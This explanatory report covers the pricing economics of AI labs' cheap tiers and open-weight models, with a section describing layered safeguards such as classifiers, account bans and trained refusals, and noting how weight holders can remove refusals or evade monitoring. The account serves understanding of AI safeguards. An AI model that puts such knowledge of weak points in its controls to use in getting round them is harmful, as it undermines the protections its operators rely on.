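# Cheap models and open-weight releases from frontier AI labs: do they keep users, and do they keep the safeguards?

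## What are cheap tiers and open-weight releases?

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, usually sell more than one model at a time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offer a flagship, which is their most capable and most expensive model on general sale, and a cheap tier, which is a smaller model sold at a fraction of the flagship's price or offered for free. Some labs also release models with open weights. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside a model that training sets, and publishing them lets anyone run, copy and alter the model on their own machines.

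Both practices bring the labs into competition with developers whose models, often open-weight, cost much less than the labs' flagships. The best known of these low-cost rivals are DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, both Chinese. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that by July 2026, cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to show that their own models were worth the extra money.

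### Tokens and token prices

Labs charge software developers by the token, a chunk of text that is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. In English, a thousand tokens come to roughly 750 words. Labs list prices in US dollars per million tokens, with one price for input (the text the customer sends) and another for output (the text the model produces). Output usually costs several times as much as input because a model can process a whole input in parallel but has to generate its answer one token at a time, with a pass through the network for each.

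Take a shop that uses a model to answer customers' emails. The shop's instructions and the email come to 1,000 tokens, the reply to 500. At the end of July 2026 OpenAI charged $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output on GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheap tier, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his weblog. One reply therefore cost

1,000 × $0.20 / 1,000,000 + 500 × $1.20 / 1,000,000 = $0.0002 + $0.0006 = $0.0008,

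or less than a tenth of a cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the time, cost $5 and $30 in the launch prices that Willison quotes, so the same reply came to two cents, 25 times as much. For a single email the difference is trivial. A firm that answers a million of them pays $800 or $20,000. (OpenAI has since brought out newer models, and these prices serve only as an illustration.)

The cost of a request depends on more than the list price. Current models can produce a long internal chain of thought before they reply, and labs charge for it as output. If Luna produced 2,000 tokens of reasoning about the email, the cost would rise fourfold, to $0.0032. OpenAI also takes 90 per cent off the price of input that it has recently processed and stored, such as the shop's standing instructions. People who use ChatGPT in a browser pay a monthly fee or nothing, instead of a price per token. OpenAI bears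 the cost of every answer, which gives it a reason to put free users on a small model.

### How a lab makes a smaller model

A model's running costs depend heavily on its size. To produce one token, a computer performs about two arithmetic operations for every parameter in use, and it must hold all the parameters in the memory of expensive chips. A model with a tenth of the parameters needs around a tenth of the arithmetic per token and fits on fewer chips. Many recent models reduce the arithmetic further with a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's parts. A lab can also cut costs by limiting how much reasoning a model generates before its answer.

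A small model trained on the same raw text as a large one is generally weaker. Labs close part of the gap by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The lab sends the large model many prompts, records its answers or, in a finer-grained version, the probability it gives to each possible next token, and trains the small model to reproduce them. These answers are cleaner than most of the web, but the small model tends to lose rare facts and skills that the prompts did not cover. Refusals of dangerous requests can also carry over, but only if the prompts include such requests. Competitors can distil a flagship model too, by collecting its answers. OpenAI lists distillation, along with biology and cybersecurity, among the areas covered by the safeguards of its GPT-6.2 models, according to GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe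 za to płacić*.

Labs seldom publish how they made a particular product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on the versions it released that August, mentions Luna's "smaller size" but gives no parameter count. Luna is plausibly a distilled version of Sol, but this is only a guess. Price also has no fixed relationship to size. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 per cent three weeks after launch, and its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to more efficient serving, not a smaller model.

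### The product lines

OpenAI used to call its small models "mini" and its smallest ones "nano". GPT-4o mini appeared in July 2024, and GPT-4.1 mini replaced it in ChatGPT the following May, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Switches Default Model to GPT-4.1 Mini for All Users* (2025). The names changed with the GPT-5.6 family in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced Sol as the flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and Luna as the fast, affordable one.

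Sol was the flagship only in the GPT-5.6 generation. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which ranks above Sol, and on its release list OpenAI now advertises GPT-6.1 Sol as close to Astra at one-fifth of the token prices. The order from the top is now Astra, Sol, Terra, Luna.

Anthropic's cheap tier is Claude Haiku, which sits below its Sonnet and Opus models. Google has Gemini Flash and the even cheaper Flash-Lite. When Luna's price fell, Willison compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The three lines compete for much the same work, handling high volumes of fairly simple requests.

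OpenAI released a separate line of open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The numbers in the names are the approximate parameter counts in billions. The model files are free, but users pay for hardware or pay a hosting company to run them.

### The model that free users get

Since October 2026, free users of ChatGPT have talked to GPT-6 Luna by default. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* assign GPT-6 Luna to the Free and Go plans, and GPT-6 Sol to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. The Go subscription cost $8 in July, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026). On 23 November, OpenAI began moving the four higher-priced plans to GPT-6.2 but gave no date for Free and Go, which stayed on GPT-6 Luna, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI запускає GPT-6.2*.

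Until December 2025, ChatGPT sent some of free users' harder questions to a stronger reasoning model. OpenAI then ended that routing for Free and Go to save money, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. In August 2026 the company made GPT-5.6 Luna the free default and promised free users unlimited text chats and a "Think" button that gives Luna more time on a hard question. A critical article, The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, pointed out that free users no longer had any access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was a step up from GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous free default. The Decoder accepted this but kept its criticism. The two claims are compatible, because the free service had improved but no longer included the best models.

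OpenAI reported in *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that 1 billion people use ChatGPT each week, but did not break the figure down by plan. Most of them probably do not pay. If so, the cheap tier's model is the only OpenAI model most of them ever use.

In August 2026, the name "GPT-5.6 Luna" referred to two different models. The August version ran in ordinary chats, while a July version remained in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work, its service for longer tasks. Test results for one version don't necessarily apply to the other.

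### Hosted models and open weights

Luna, Haiku and Flash are hosted models, which means they run on servers the lab controls or contracts for. The customer sends a request to those servers and receives only the answer. The lab can inspect the traffic, refuse a customer, correct the model or replace it, as OpenAI did when it retired GPT-5.5 Instant as the free default within days.

With gpt-oss the file itself changes hands. A user can run it with no connection to OpenAI, train it further on new examples and pass the result on. OpenAI sees none of this and cannot recall the file. ("Open weights" is a narrower term than "open source", since developers who publish weights often keep the training data and much of the training code to themselves.)

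Much open-weight use falls between these cases. A cloud company downloads the weights and sells access by the token, so the user has a hosted service, but the lab that trained the model doesn't run it. The cloud company then decides whether to monitor the traffic.

### The layers of protection

Labs protect a hosted model in layers, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes them in detail. OpenAI first filters the training data to reduce personal information, and it uses classifiers (models that sort text into categories) to reduce harmful material such as sexual content involving minors.

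Model-level safeguards are safe behaviours that the lab trains into the model itself, especially refusing harmful requests. OpenAI trains the GPT-5.6 models to withhold biological, chemical and cybersecurity content that its policies forbid. For biology, it keeps this training separate from its classifier training, so that the model and the classifiers are less likely to fail on the same request.

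The remaining safeguards are system-level, meaning they surround the model and depend on whoever operates the service. Real-time classifiers check a conversation as it happens. In the GPT-5.6 family, a fast classifier first determines whether a message touches on biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model identifies what kind of threat, if any, the answer poses and blocks the high-risk kinds. OpenAI describes this second model as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier whose weights it has published. Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which track the numbers inside the model while it computes. When the pattern suggests a harmful answer, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until a separate check clears or stops it.

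Account enforcement is based on a customer's conduct over time rather than a single conversation. OpenAI may review an account that crosses set risk thresholds, using automated systems and sometimes human reviewers, and can then restrict, suspend or ban it. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, which allows OpenAI to act against one person without restricting the product's other users.

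Identity-gated access loosens restrictions for people who prove who they are. Security researchers can apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, and life-science organisations can apply to Trusted Access for Biology Research. Members get some of the help that the default settings block because both attackers and defenders could use it. Monitoring continues, and the highest-risk requests stay blocked.

| Layer | Needs a host? | What remains for someone who runs the weights alone |
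|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | No | Gaps in the model's knowledge, until further training fills them |
| Model-level safeguards | No | Trained refusals, until further training removes them |
| Real-time classifiers | Yes | Nothing, unless that person installs a filter |
| Account enforcement | Yes | Nothing |
| Identity-gated access | Yes | Nothing |

OpenAI's case for stacking these layers is that serious harm takes many successful steps. In cybersecurity, it assumes an attacker needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so frequent refusals and bans wear the attacker down even though a single trick may work. This argument depends on a host monitoring use. Someone who has the model weights can try a thousand phrasings overnight and has no account to lose.

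### Capability thresholds and system cards

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a lab's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High for biological and chemical risk if it could help novices make and use known biological or chemical threats. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

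A low-priced model can still reach these thresholds. OpenAI treated Luna as High in both biology and cybersecurity from its launch in July 2026, the same rating as Sol. GPT-6 Luna kept that rating in October, and OpenAI carried over the GPT-5.6 safeguards, according to 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026). Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the safeguards added in response, including encrypting the model's files and monitoring customers' use of the model with tools for harmful actions that nobody requested. The GPT-6.2 that paying users received in November is also at Critical, GeekWeek reported, so paying users now get a model at that threshold in the same chat window where free users get one below it.

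A system card is a lab's report on a model's safety tests and safeguards, usually published on the day of release. The lab chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and writes the text, so a card is a company's account of its own product. Cards can still include unwelcome findings. The GPT-5.6 card, for example, records that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found ways around the cyber safeguards in every round of testing.

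OpenAI runs many of its safety tests on the model without system-level safeguards and uses deliberately difficult prompts, so the failure rates in its cards don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary conversations. Cheap models also tend to share their documentation with larger ones. Luna appears in the same GPT-5.6 card as Sol and Terra, and OpenAI first documented GPT-6 Luna in an appendix added to Astra's card nearly three weeks after the card came out.

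The commercial question is therefore whether cheap tiers and open-weight releases keep users who would otherwise leave for DeepSeek or Qwen, and the safety question is how much of the flagship model's protection the cheaper models retain.

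## Why would a lab undercut its own flagship?

A cheap tier takes some business from the flagship. A firm that pays for OpenAI's flagship, Sol, may find that the cheaper Luna answers its emails well enough, and switch. Moving from a lab's flagship to the same lab's cheap tier is downshifting. Any company that sells two qualities of one product runs the same risk, which economists have studied for decades in printers, microprocessors and air travel.

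### Versioning

In 1990 IBM began selling a cheaper version of its laser printer that printed at half the speed. A computer magazine found that the two machines were identical except for extra chips IBM had put in the cheaper one to slow it down, as the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) recounts. Deneckere and McAfee's *Damaged Goods* (1996) explains such cases as price discrimination, charging customers different amounts according to what they are willing to pay. Offices that needed speed still bought the expensive printer, and IBM gained buyers who would never have paid for it.

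A weaker version doesn't always raise profits. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, worked out the condition for two versions that cost the same to make. Let v be the most a customer would pay for the full version, λ(v) the most the same customer would pay for the weaker one, and c the cost of making either. Selling both is profitable if the ratio

(λ(v) − c) / (v − c)

falls as v rises, around the price at which the seller would offer the full version alone. The weaker version must therefore keep most of its value for customers with modest needs and lose most of it for those who pay best. If it is worth the same fraction of the full version to everyone, the seller does better without it.

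Adding a cheap model can lower or raise a lab's earnings, depending on how much each customer values it. Suppose a law firm would pay $10 for the flagship, a shop would pay $2, and running costs are zero. If the lab sells only the flagship, it charges $10 and earns $10 from the law firm. Now suppose it adds a cheap model worth half as much as the flagship to each customer. The shop pays $1 for it, but the law firm could also buy this $5 value for $1, so the lab has to cut the flagship's price to $6 to keep that sale, and it earns $7 in total. If the cheap model is instead worth $1.80 to the shop and only $2 to the law firm, the lab can charge $1.80 for it and $9.80 for the flagship, earning $11.60.

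For AI, this predicts a cheap tier that handles routine requests almost as well as the flagship but does much worse on long, difficult ones. Distillation tends to produce roughly that pattern anyway. Small models also cost less to run, unlike IBM's slowed-down printer, so a lab can have good reason to sell one even where McAfee's condition fails. But each improvement on difficult work makes the cheap tier more attractive to customers who pay for the flagship.

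### Fighting brands

Versioning can be profitable without any competitor, whereas a fighting brand is a cheaper product that a company launches because a competitor has entered the low end of the market. *Multiproduct Quality Competition* (Johnson and Myatt, 2002) describes how Intel brought out the 486SX chip at $258, against $588 for the 486DX, after AMD entered the market for the previous generation. The 486SX was the same chip with one unit disabled. British Airways started a no-frills airline, Go, after easyJet appeared. The computer maker DEC did the opposite when competition grew in home computers, leaving that market in 1996 to concentrate on its more expensive machines.

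Johnson and Myatt trace the difference to how customers' willingness to pay is distributed. If it declines gradually from one customer to the next, a company facing a cheap entrant tends to cut back at the low end, because every extra cheap unit also lowers the price of its best product. If customers fall into two distinct groups, the company may expand there instead. In an invented example that satisfies the model's conditions, 40 of 100 customers value quality five times as much as the other 60, and production costs nothing. A lone seller earns the most by selling one high-quality product to the 40. Now a rival sells 50 units of a basic product. The 40 can't absorb them all, so the basic price falls to what the other 60 will pay, whatever the first company does. Since the company no longer protects anything by staying out of the low end, it sells basic units to the remaining 10 customers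 and still reserves the high-quality product for the 40.

AI customers plausibly fall into such groups, with programmers and law firms in one and companies that process text in bulk in the other. In that case, we would expect a lab to launch a cheap tier, or cut its price, after a low-cost rival gains ground, and to make that tier at least as good as the rival's weakest product. The first cheap tiers don't fit this timing well, since GPT-4o mini came out half a year before DeepSeek became widely known outside China. Later price cuts could still be a response to low-cost rivals.

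Alex Smolin, an economist at the Toulouse School of Economics, expects proprietary labs to respond with price cuts higher up the range. In TSE's *How should AI be priced?* (2026), he argues that users who get little value from AI will take the cheap open model anyway, while the most demanding will stay with the premium one. The proprietary company should therefore cut prices for the users in between, who might switch or split their work between suppliers. On this view, a defensive price cut belongs on a model like Terra, and a lab that cuts the price of only its smallest model is competing for customers it will probably lose.

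### When a cheap tier pays

Whether a cheap tier pays depends on how many customers it saves and how many it moves down. Let s be the number of customers who would otherwise have gone to a low-cost rival, and k the number who would have stayed on the flagship but downshift. The lab earns a margin (price minus running cost) of m_L on each cheap-tier customer and m_H on each flagship customer. Every customer saved brings in m_L, and every downshifter costs the difference between the margins, so the cheap tier pays when

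s · m_L > k · (m_H − m_L).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cheap tier saves 40 customers and that the margins m_L and m_H are 0.4 and 6. The saved customers bring in 40 × 0.4 = 16. Each downshifter costs the lab 6 − 0.4 = 5.6, so a third downshifter puts it at a loss. The fifteenfold gap between these margins is close to real price gaps. In May 2026, GPT 5.4 cost 12 times as much per output token as GPT 5.4-nano, according to the price list in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026).

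If a fifth of the 40 buy the flagship in a second period, those eight bring in 48 and the other 32 bring in 12.8. With the 16 from the first period, the total is 76.8. If the downshifters stay on the cheap tier for both periods, each costs the lab 11.2, so it can afford six of them.

| Invented scenario | Gain from the 40 saved | Cost per downshifter | Downshifters the lab can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
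| One period | 16 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Two periods, nobody upgrades | 32 | 11.2 | 2 |
| Two periods, a tenth upgrade | 54.4 | 11.2 | 4 |
| Two periods, a fifth upgrade | 76.8 | 11.2 | 6 |
| One period, cheap-tier margin doubles to 0.8 | 32 | 5.2 | 6 |

Keeping customers longer doesn't help by itself, because those who switch down from the flagship stay longer too. For retention to be profitable, customers must later upgrade or falling costs must widen the cheap tier's margin. Falling costs are less reliable than upgrades, because rivals' costs fall too and competition may force the lab to pass the savings on to customers.

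If a customer who moves from Sol to Luna would otherwise have left for DeepSeek, the lab has kept that customer, even though its records show only a downgrade. As low-cost rivals improve, more of the customers who downgrade fall into this group, and the cheap tier becomes easier to justify. IBM faced the same calculation when it slowed down its printer, because Hewlett-Packard already sold a cheaper substitute.

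Cutting the price of an existing cheap tier costs the lab more than the formula allows for, because everyone already using it pays less too. With 100 existing customers and a cut worth 0.1 for each, the lab loses another 10, which leaves room for only one downshifter in the one-period example. Extra usage may not make up the difference. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) puts the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models just above one, so a 1 per cent price cut raises usage by slightly more than 1 per cent. Revenue then barely changes, but the lab has more tokens to serve. The estimate is preliminary, and demand could respond more over several years as companies build new products on cheap models.

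### Switching costs and multi-homing

The upgrade share depends on whether saved customers buy from the same lab when they later need a better model. Switching costs make that more likely. They arise when changing supplier means repeating an investment, such as learning a program or setting up a bank account. According to Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005), companies usually respond by offering bargains to win customers, then charging them more once leaving has become expensive. If a company has to charge old and new customers the same price, a large customer base pushes the price up, because the company gains more from its existing customers than from winning new ones. Entrants can then undercut it. On this theory, a lab with hundreds of millions of users would be slow to cut prices unless it expected strong growth or thought its users could leave easily.

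Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, apply the idea to companies that build products on a lab's model. These companies gradually learn how the model fails and how to adjust their instructions and tests, and some of this knowledge is useless with another model. In the paper's two-period theoretical model, a lab sets its price and its degree of openness before a rival arrives. If the learning is weak, the lab charges a high price and accepts losing the customer later. If the learning is stronger, the lab keeps the high price but discloses less to make switching harder. The lab gains from a low initial price only when the learning is very strong, because the customer's experience then secures the later revenue. Customers are harder to keep if they can take most of their experience with them.

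Customers can switch between AI models fairly easily because many suppliers accept requests in similar formats. They can also use several models at once, which economists call multi-homing. Xu and colleagues mention the coding tool Cursor, which combines models from several developers. A company might use Luna for its emails and Claude Opus for its legal questions, so OpenAI would keep the customer but not gain an upgrade. Demirer and colleagues found that a growing share of companies use more than one model, though most still concentrate on a single one. They interpret the extra models as experiments. They also found frequent turnover among the leading models. Concentration on one model favours upgrades within the same lab, but the turnover suggests that many customers eventually leave. The one-fifth assumed in the example is therefore optimistic, and a tenth may be more realistic.

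### What can a lab gain from giving a model away?

With open weights, the lab has no direct revenue to offset its losses. OpenAI earns nothing when someone downloads gpt-oss, and a cloud company that sells access to it keeps the token revenue. With m_L at zero, the left side of the condition is zero, and each flagship customer who switches to the free model costs the lab the full margin of 6. Two such customers cost 12, so the 40 customers saved would have to bring in 0.3 each by some indirect route. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) notes that economic models often treat open release as a competitive move, a way to reduce costs or enter price-sensitive markets, but the lab still has to recover the lost margin.

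One possibility is developer habits. People who learn OpenAI's prompt formats on gpt-oss, and build tools around it, may find a hosted OpenAI model the natural next step, or at least may not get used to Qwen. This is plausible but probably weak. Common programs for running open models work with Qwen and gpt-oss alike, and public information about one model can make a competing model easier to adopt. In the model of Xu and colleagues, a lab chooses full openness only when it doesn't expect to keep the customer. (That lab still collects a licence fee, so the comparison with gpt-oss is loose.)

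A free model can also support sales of the flagship when customers use both. A hospital could process patient records with gpt-oss on its own machines and send harder questions, stripped of personal details, to OpenAI's paid flagship. The free model makes the paid one more useful to a customer that never had the option of sending everything to OpenAI. But the hospital can just as easily pair gpt-oss with Anthropic's flagship.

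Some developers earn income from support and cloud services. Xu and colleagues point out that Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights and also charges customers to run the models in its cloud. This works best for a company with a large cloud business, and other hosts can offer the same weights for less. Meta had a different reason to publish weights. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) contrasts Meta, which can treat AI as a tool for its social networks, with OpenAI, whose business goal is to have the leading model. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) identifies another benefit, improvements contributed by outside developers, but finds that small companies with few products to benefit from them do better selling access. OpenAI is not small, but its main business is selling access, so it gains less from either route than Alibaba or Meta.

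The remaining explanation is pressure on rivals' prices, which is the most direct link to competition with DeepSeek and Qwen. Once anyone can host a capable model, developers can't charge much for a worse one. In the May 2026 price list, GPT-OSS cost $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output. Qwen 3.5 cost far more, at $0.60 and $3.60, though DeepSeek 3.2 was cheaper on output, at $0.45. GPT-OSS was also cheaper than OpenAI's GPT 5.4-nano, at $0.20 and $1.25, so it put pressure on OpenAI's cheap tier as well. Demirer and colleagues found that open models already cost 90 per cent less than closed models of equal ability, so a free release can take users from these developers but has little room to push their prices lower.

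Hybrid use therefore looks like the most promising return for OpenAI, and even that depends on customers choosing its flagship for the difficult work.

### Other reasons for low prices

Labs might sell cheap models even if DeepSeek and Qwen did not exist. *Determinants of product lines* (Johnson and Myatt, 2018) shows that companies can have reason to offer several qualities even without strategic motives such as softening competition. The simplest alternative explanation is falling serving costs, the reason OpenAI gave for Luna's price cut. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the mid-range, while flagship prices show almost no trend. This pattern is consistent with falling costs, because labs keep replacing their flagships with new models that use more computation, but it is also consistent with competition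 being strongest among the cheapest models.

A lab's margin per token would show whether it cut a price because its costs fell or because it wanted to keep customers from leaving for a rival. If costs drive the cut, the margin stays about the same, and cuts follow technical improvements whether or not a rival has released anything. A defensive cut shrinks the margin and comes soon after a rival's release or a visible loss of customers. Labs don't publish margins for individual models. If the size of the lab's model were known, the prices that competing hosts charge for an open-weight model of similar size would give a rough idea of its serving costs.

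Demand for high-volume work could also explain the cheap tier. Sorting millions of documents is worthwhile at Luna's prices but often not at Sol's. Flagship models also increasingly hand parts of a long task to subagents, separate model instances that each work on one part. A cheap model can do much of that work, and the cheap tier then supports flagship sales. If this explanation is right, customers should buy more of both, and cheap-tier usage should grow through tasks that nobody previously gave to a model. If the cheap tier is mainly defensive, its users should instead be people who were trying out DeepSeek or Qwen, or had already moved work there.

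The frontier labs also compete with each other, and OpenAI may care more about losing a Luna customer to Google than to Alibaba. A price cut aimed at Google should follow changes in Gemini's prices and appear even in markets, such as some government work, where customers refuse to use Chinese models. A cut aimed at DeepSeek should be deepest where customers can easily adopt its models. A single cut can also respond to both, since Google may have lowered its own prices because of DeepSeek. To separate the two motives, a researcher would need to know where customers went when the price gap widened and whether they came back when it narrowed.

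## How have prices moved, and whom were the cuts aimed at?

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini in July 2024, it charged almost the same as DeepSeek for input and about twice as much for output. In July 2026 its new cheap tier, GPT-5.6 Luna, started at seven times DeepSeek's price for input and 21 times for output. OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80 per cent and roughly halved the new price with the next version, which brought it below DeepSeek's for ordinary requests.

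### The price record

All prices are in dollars per million tokens (input / output), for short prompts without discounts. DeepSeek sets its latest prices in yuan, which this report converts at seven yuan to the dollar.

| Date | Frontier lab's small model | Price | DeepSeek at the time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | GPT-4o mini | $0.15 / $0.60 | V2 | $0.14 / $0.28 |
| August 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, after a cut | $0.075 / $0.30 | V2 | $0.14 / $0.28 |
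| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | $1.00 / $5.00 | V2.5 | $0.14 / $0.28 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 nano | $0.10 / $0.40 | V3 | $0.27 / $1.10 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 nano | $0.05 / $0.40 | V3 | $0.27 / $1.10 |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 / $5.00 | V3.2 | $0.28 / $0.42 |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 / $1.50 | V3.2 | $0.28 / $0.42 |
| Early July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, at launch | $1.00 / $6.00 | V4 Flash | $0.14 / $0.28 |
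| 30 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | $0.20 / $1.20 | V4 Flash | $0.14 / $0.28 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | V4.1 Flash | $0.14 / $0.57 off-peak, $0.29 / $1.14 peak |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | V4.1 Flash | as above |

Google made the first big cut in August 2024, less than a month after OpenAI released GPT-4o mini. It lowered the price of Gemini 1.5 Flash from $0.35 and $1.05 to half that of GPT-4o mini. By November it also sold a smaller model, Flash-8B, at about $0.04 and $0.15, according to a price table Willison published that month.

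Anthropic instead raised the price of its small model. Tech.co's *Anthropic’s New Claude Haiku AI Tool Has Increased in Price Already* reports that the company had planned to sell Claude 3.5 Haiku at the price of the older Claude 3 Haiku, $0.25 and $1.25, but quadrupled it, citing the new model's greater intelligence. A month later it cut the price by 20 per cent, a change Willison found buried in a post about Amazon's cloud (*Claude 3.5 Haiku price drops by 20%*). Haiku 4.5 returned to $1 and $5 in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* says the model has similar coding ability to the company's Sonnet 4 at a third of the cost. For nearly two years, then, Anthropic charged several times as much for its small model as DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google did for theirs.

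OpenAI's prices didn't fall steadily either. GPT-5 nano, released in August 2025, still has a lower input price than GPT-6 Luna. Willison (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, and a new price war*, calls the nano models far weaker. OpenAI will shut GPT-5 nano down on 11 December, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The 80 per cent cut in July only brought Luna down to about the price of GPT 5.4-nano, an earlier small model. But buyers did get more for their money. OpenAI says Luna matches the best models of a year earlier at about 6 per cent of their cost per task.

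The decline in prices is much clearer for a fixed level of ability. Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cheapest model able to match GPT-3.5 on a general-knowledge test cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024.

The prices of GPT-6 Luna and Haiku 5.5 did not change through November 2026, but Google raised the price of its everyday model. Gemini 4 Hydrogen replaced the Flash line on 12 November. It costs $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output, which is 20 and 25 times the price of Gemini 1.5 Flash after its 2024 cut. Google still offers Flash-Lite at a lower price. According to TecAdmin, requests for the old Gemini 2.5 Flash will go to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in December.

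Small Qwen models seem to cost about the same as Luna. The Truthdig column *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* uses a price of about $0.47 per million output tokens for Qwen 3.8 Flash, but its price comparison comes from Google's chatbot, so the figure is only a rough guide.

### List prices and actual bills

Anthropic cut Haiku's list price by 90 per cent for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Two changes reduce the saving. Haiku 5.5 has a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and it produces more tokens from the same text. Beyond 100,000 tokens, Anthropic also charges five times as much, $0.50 for input and $2.50 for output. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, measured about 1.25 times as many tokens on one long prompt. With a slightly higher ratio of 1.3, the cost of input changes as follows:

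| Prompt in old tokens | In new tokens | Cost on Haiku 4.5 | Cost on Haiku 5.5 | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13,000 | $0.0100 | $0.0013 | 87% |
| 75,000 | 97,500 | $0.0750 | $0.0098 | 87% |
| 90,000 | 117,000 | $0.0900 | $0.0585 | 35% |

A prompt of 90,000 old tokens becomes 117,000 with the new tokenizer, and only that increase takes it over the limit. It costs 117,000 × $0.50 / 1,000,000 = $0.0585 instead of $0.09, a cut of 35 per cent (37.5 per cent with Willison's ratio) rather than 90. The higher rate applies to the whole prompt, so shortening this one by a sixth, to 75,000 old tokens, would reduce the bill by five-sixths.

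Anthropic itself gives an average saving of about 75 per cent, with the tokenizer included, The Free Press Journal reports. About 90 per cent of requests to Haiku 4.5 were below the limit, so the average looks low at first. The likely reason is that long prompts cost far more each. If Anthropic weighted its average by spending, and the new tokenizer produces 1.25 times as many tokens, long prompts must have accounted for about a quarter of the old spending:

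1.25 × (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.25,

which leaves customers paying a quarter of what they paid before.

The price match between Haiku and GPT-6 Luna also holds only for short prompts. OpenAI doesn't raise Luna's price until 272,000 tokens, and then only to $0.20 and $0.75. Between the two models' price thresholds, Haiku costs five times as much per token as Luna.

For coding agents, the price of stored input matters most, because an agent sends the whole conversation again at every step. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, estimates that stored input makes up 96 to 99 per cent of their token spending. OpenAI charges $0.01 per million stored input tokens on GPT-6 Luna. DeepSeek charges 0.02 yuan (about $0.003) off-peak on V4.1 Flash, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Sol和Luna，API价格降至低价区间挑战DeepSeek* (2026).

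Which model costs less can depend on how much of the input is already stored. Suppose an agent reads a million tokens and writes 20,000. If all the input is new, the job costs 11 cents on Luna and 15.4 cents on DeepSeek. If 95 per cent of the input is already stored, it costs 2.5 cents on Luna and 2.1 cents on DeepSeek. The comparison also depends on the time of day, because DeepSeek doubles its prices for new input and output at peak hours.

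Lower token prices don't always reduce customers' bills. Woolf notes that Vercel, which routes requests to many labs' models, found that its customers' average price per token had fallen to 43 per cent of the April 2026 level. Their total spending rose, however, because they were giving the models more work.

### o3-mini and DeepSeek R1

The best-known response to DeepSeek before 2026 was to offer free access, not to cut prices. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025 and offered it free in its chat app. On 31 January OpenAI released a small model, o3-mini, which gave free ChatGPT users some access to a reasoning model for the first time.

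R1 can't have caused the launch of o3-mini. OpenAI had announced the model in December, and on 17 January its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it would ship in about two weeks. He didn't announce free access until 23 January, three days after R1 came out. On 27 January he called R1 impressive, welcomed the new competition and promised to bring some releases forward. The free access was probably a response to R1, though the evidence is mostly the timing.

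Developers got a less generous offer. OpenAI charged them $1.10 for input and $4.40 for output on o3-mini, about twice the $0.55 and $2.19 that DeepSeek charged for R1. The higher price makes sense if OpenAI was mainly worried about losing ChatGPT users. DeepSeek's app had just reached the top of Apple's US download chart, while companies that had built products on OpenAI's models could not switch quickly.

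### The July 2026 cut

On 14 July 2026, a few days after the GPT-5.6 launch, Altman wrote that Sol was already half the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and that OpenAI would be "happy to deliver at one-quarter of the price" (Chang, 2026, *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*). On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80 per cent and that of its mid-range model, Terra, by 20 per cent, but left Sol's price unchanged.

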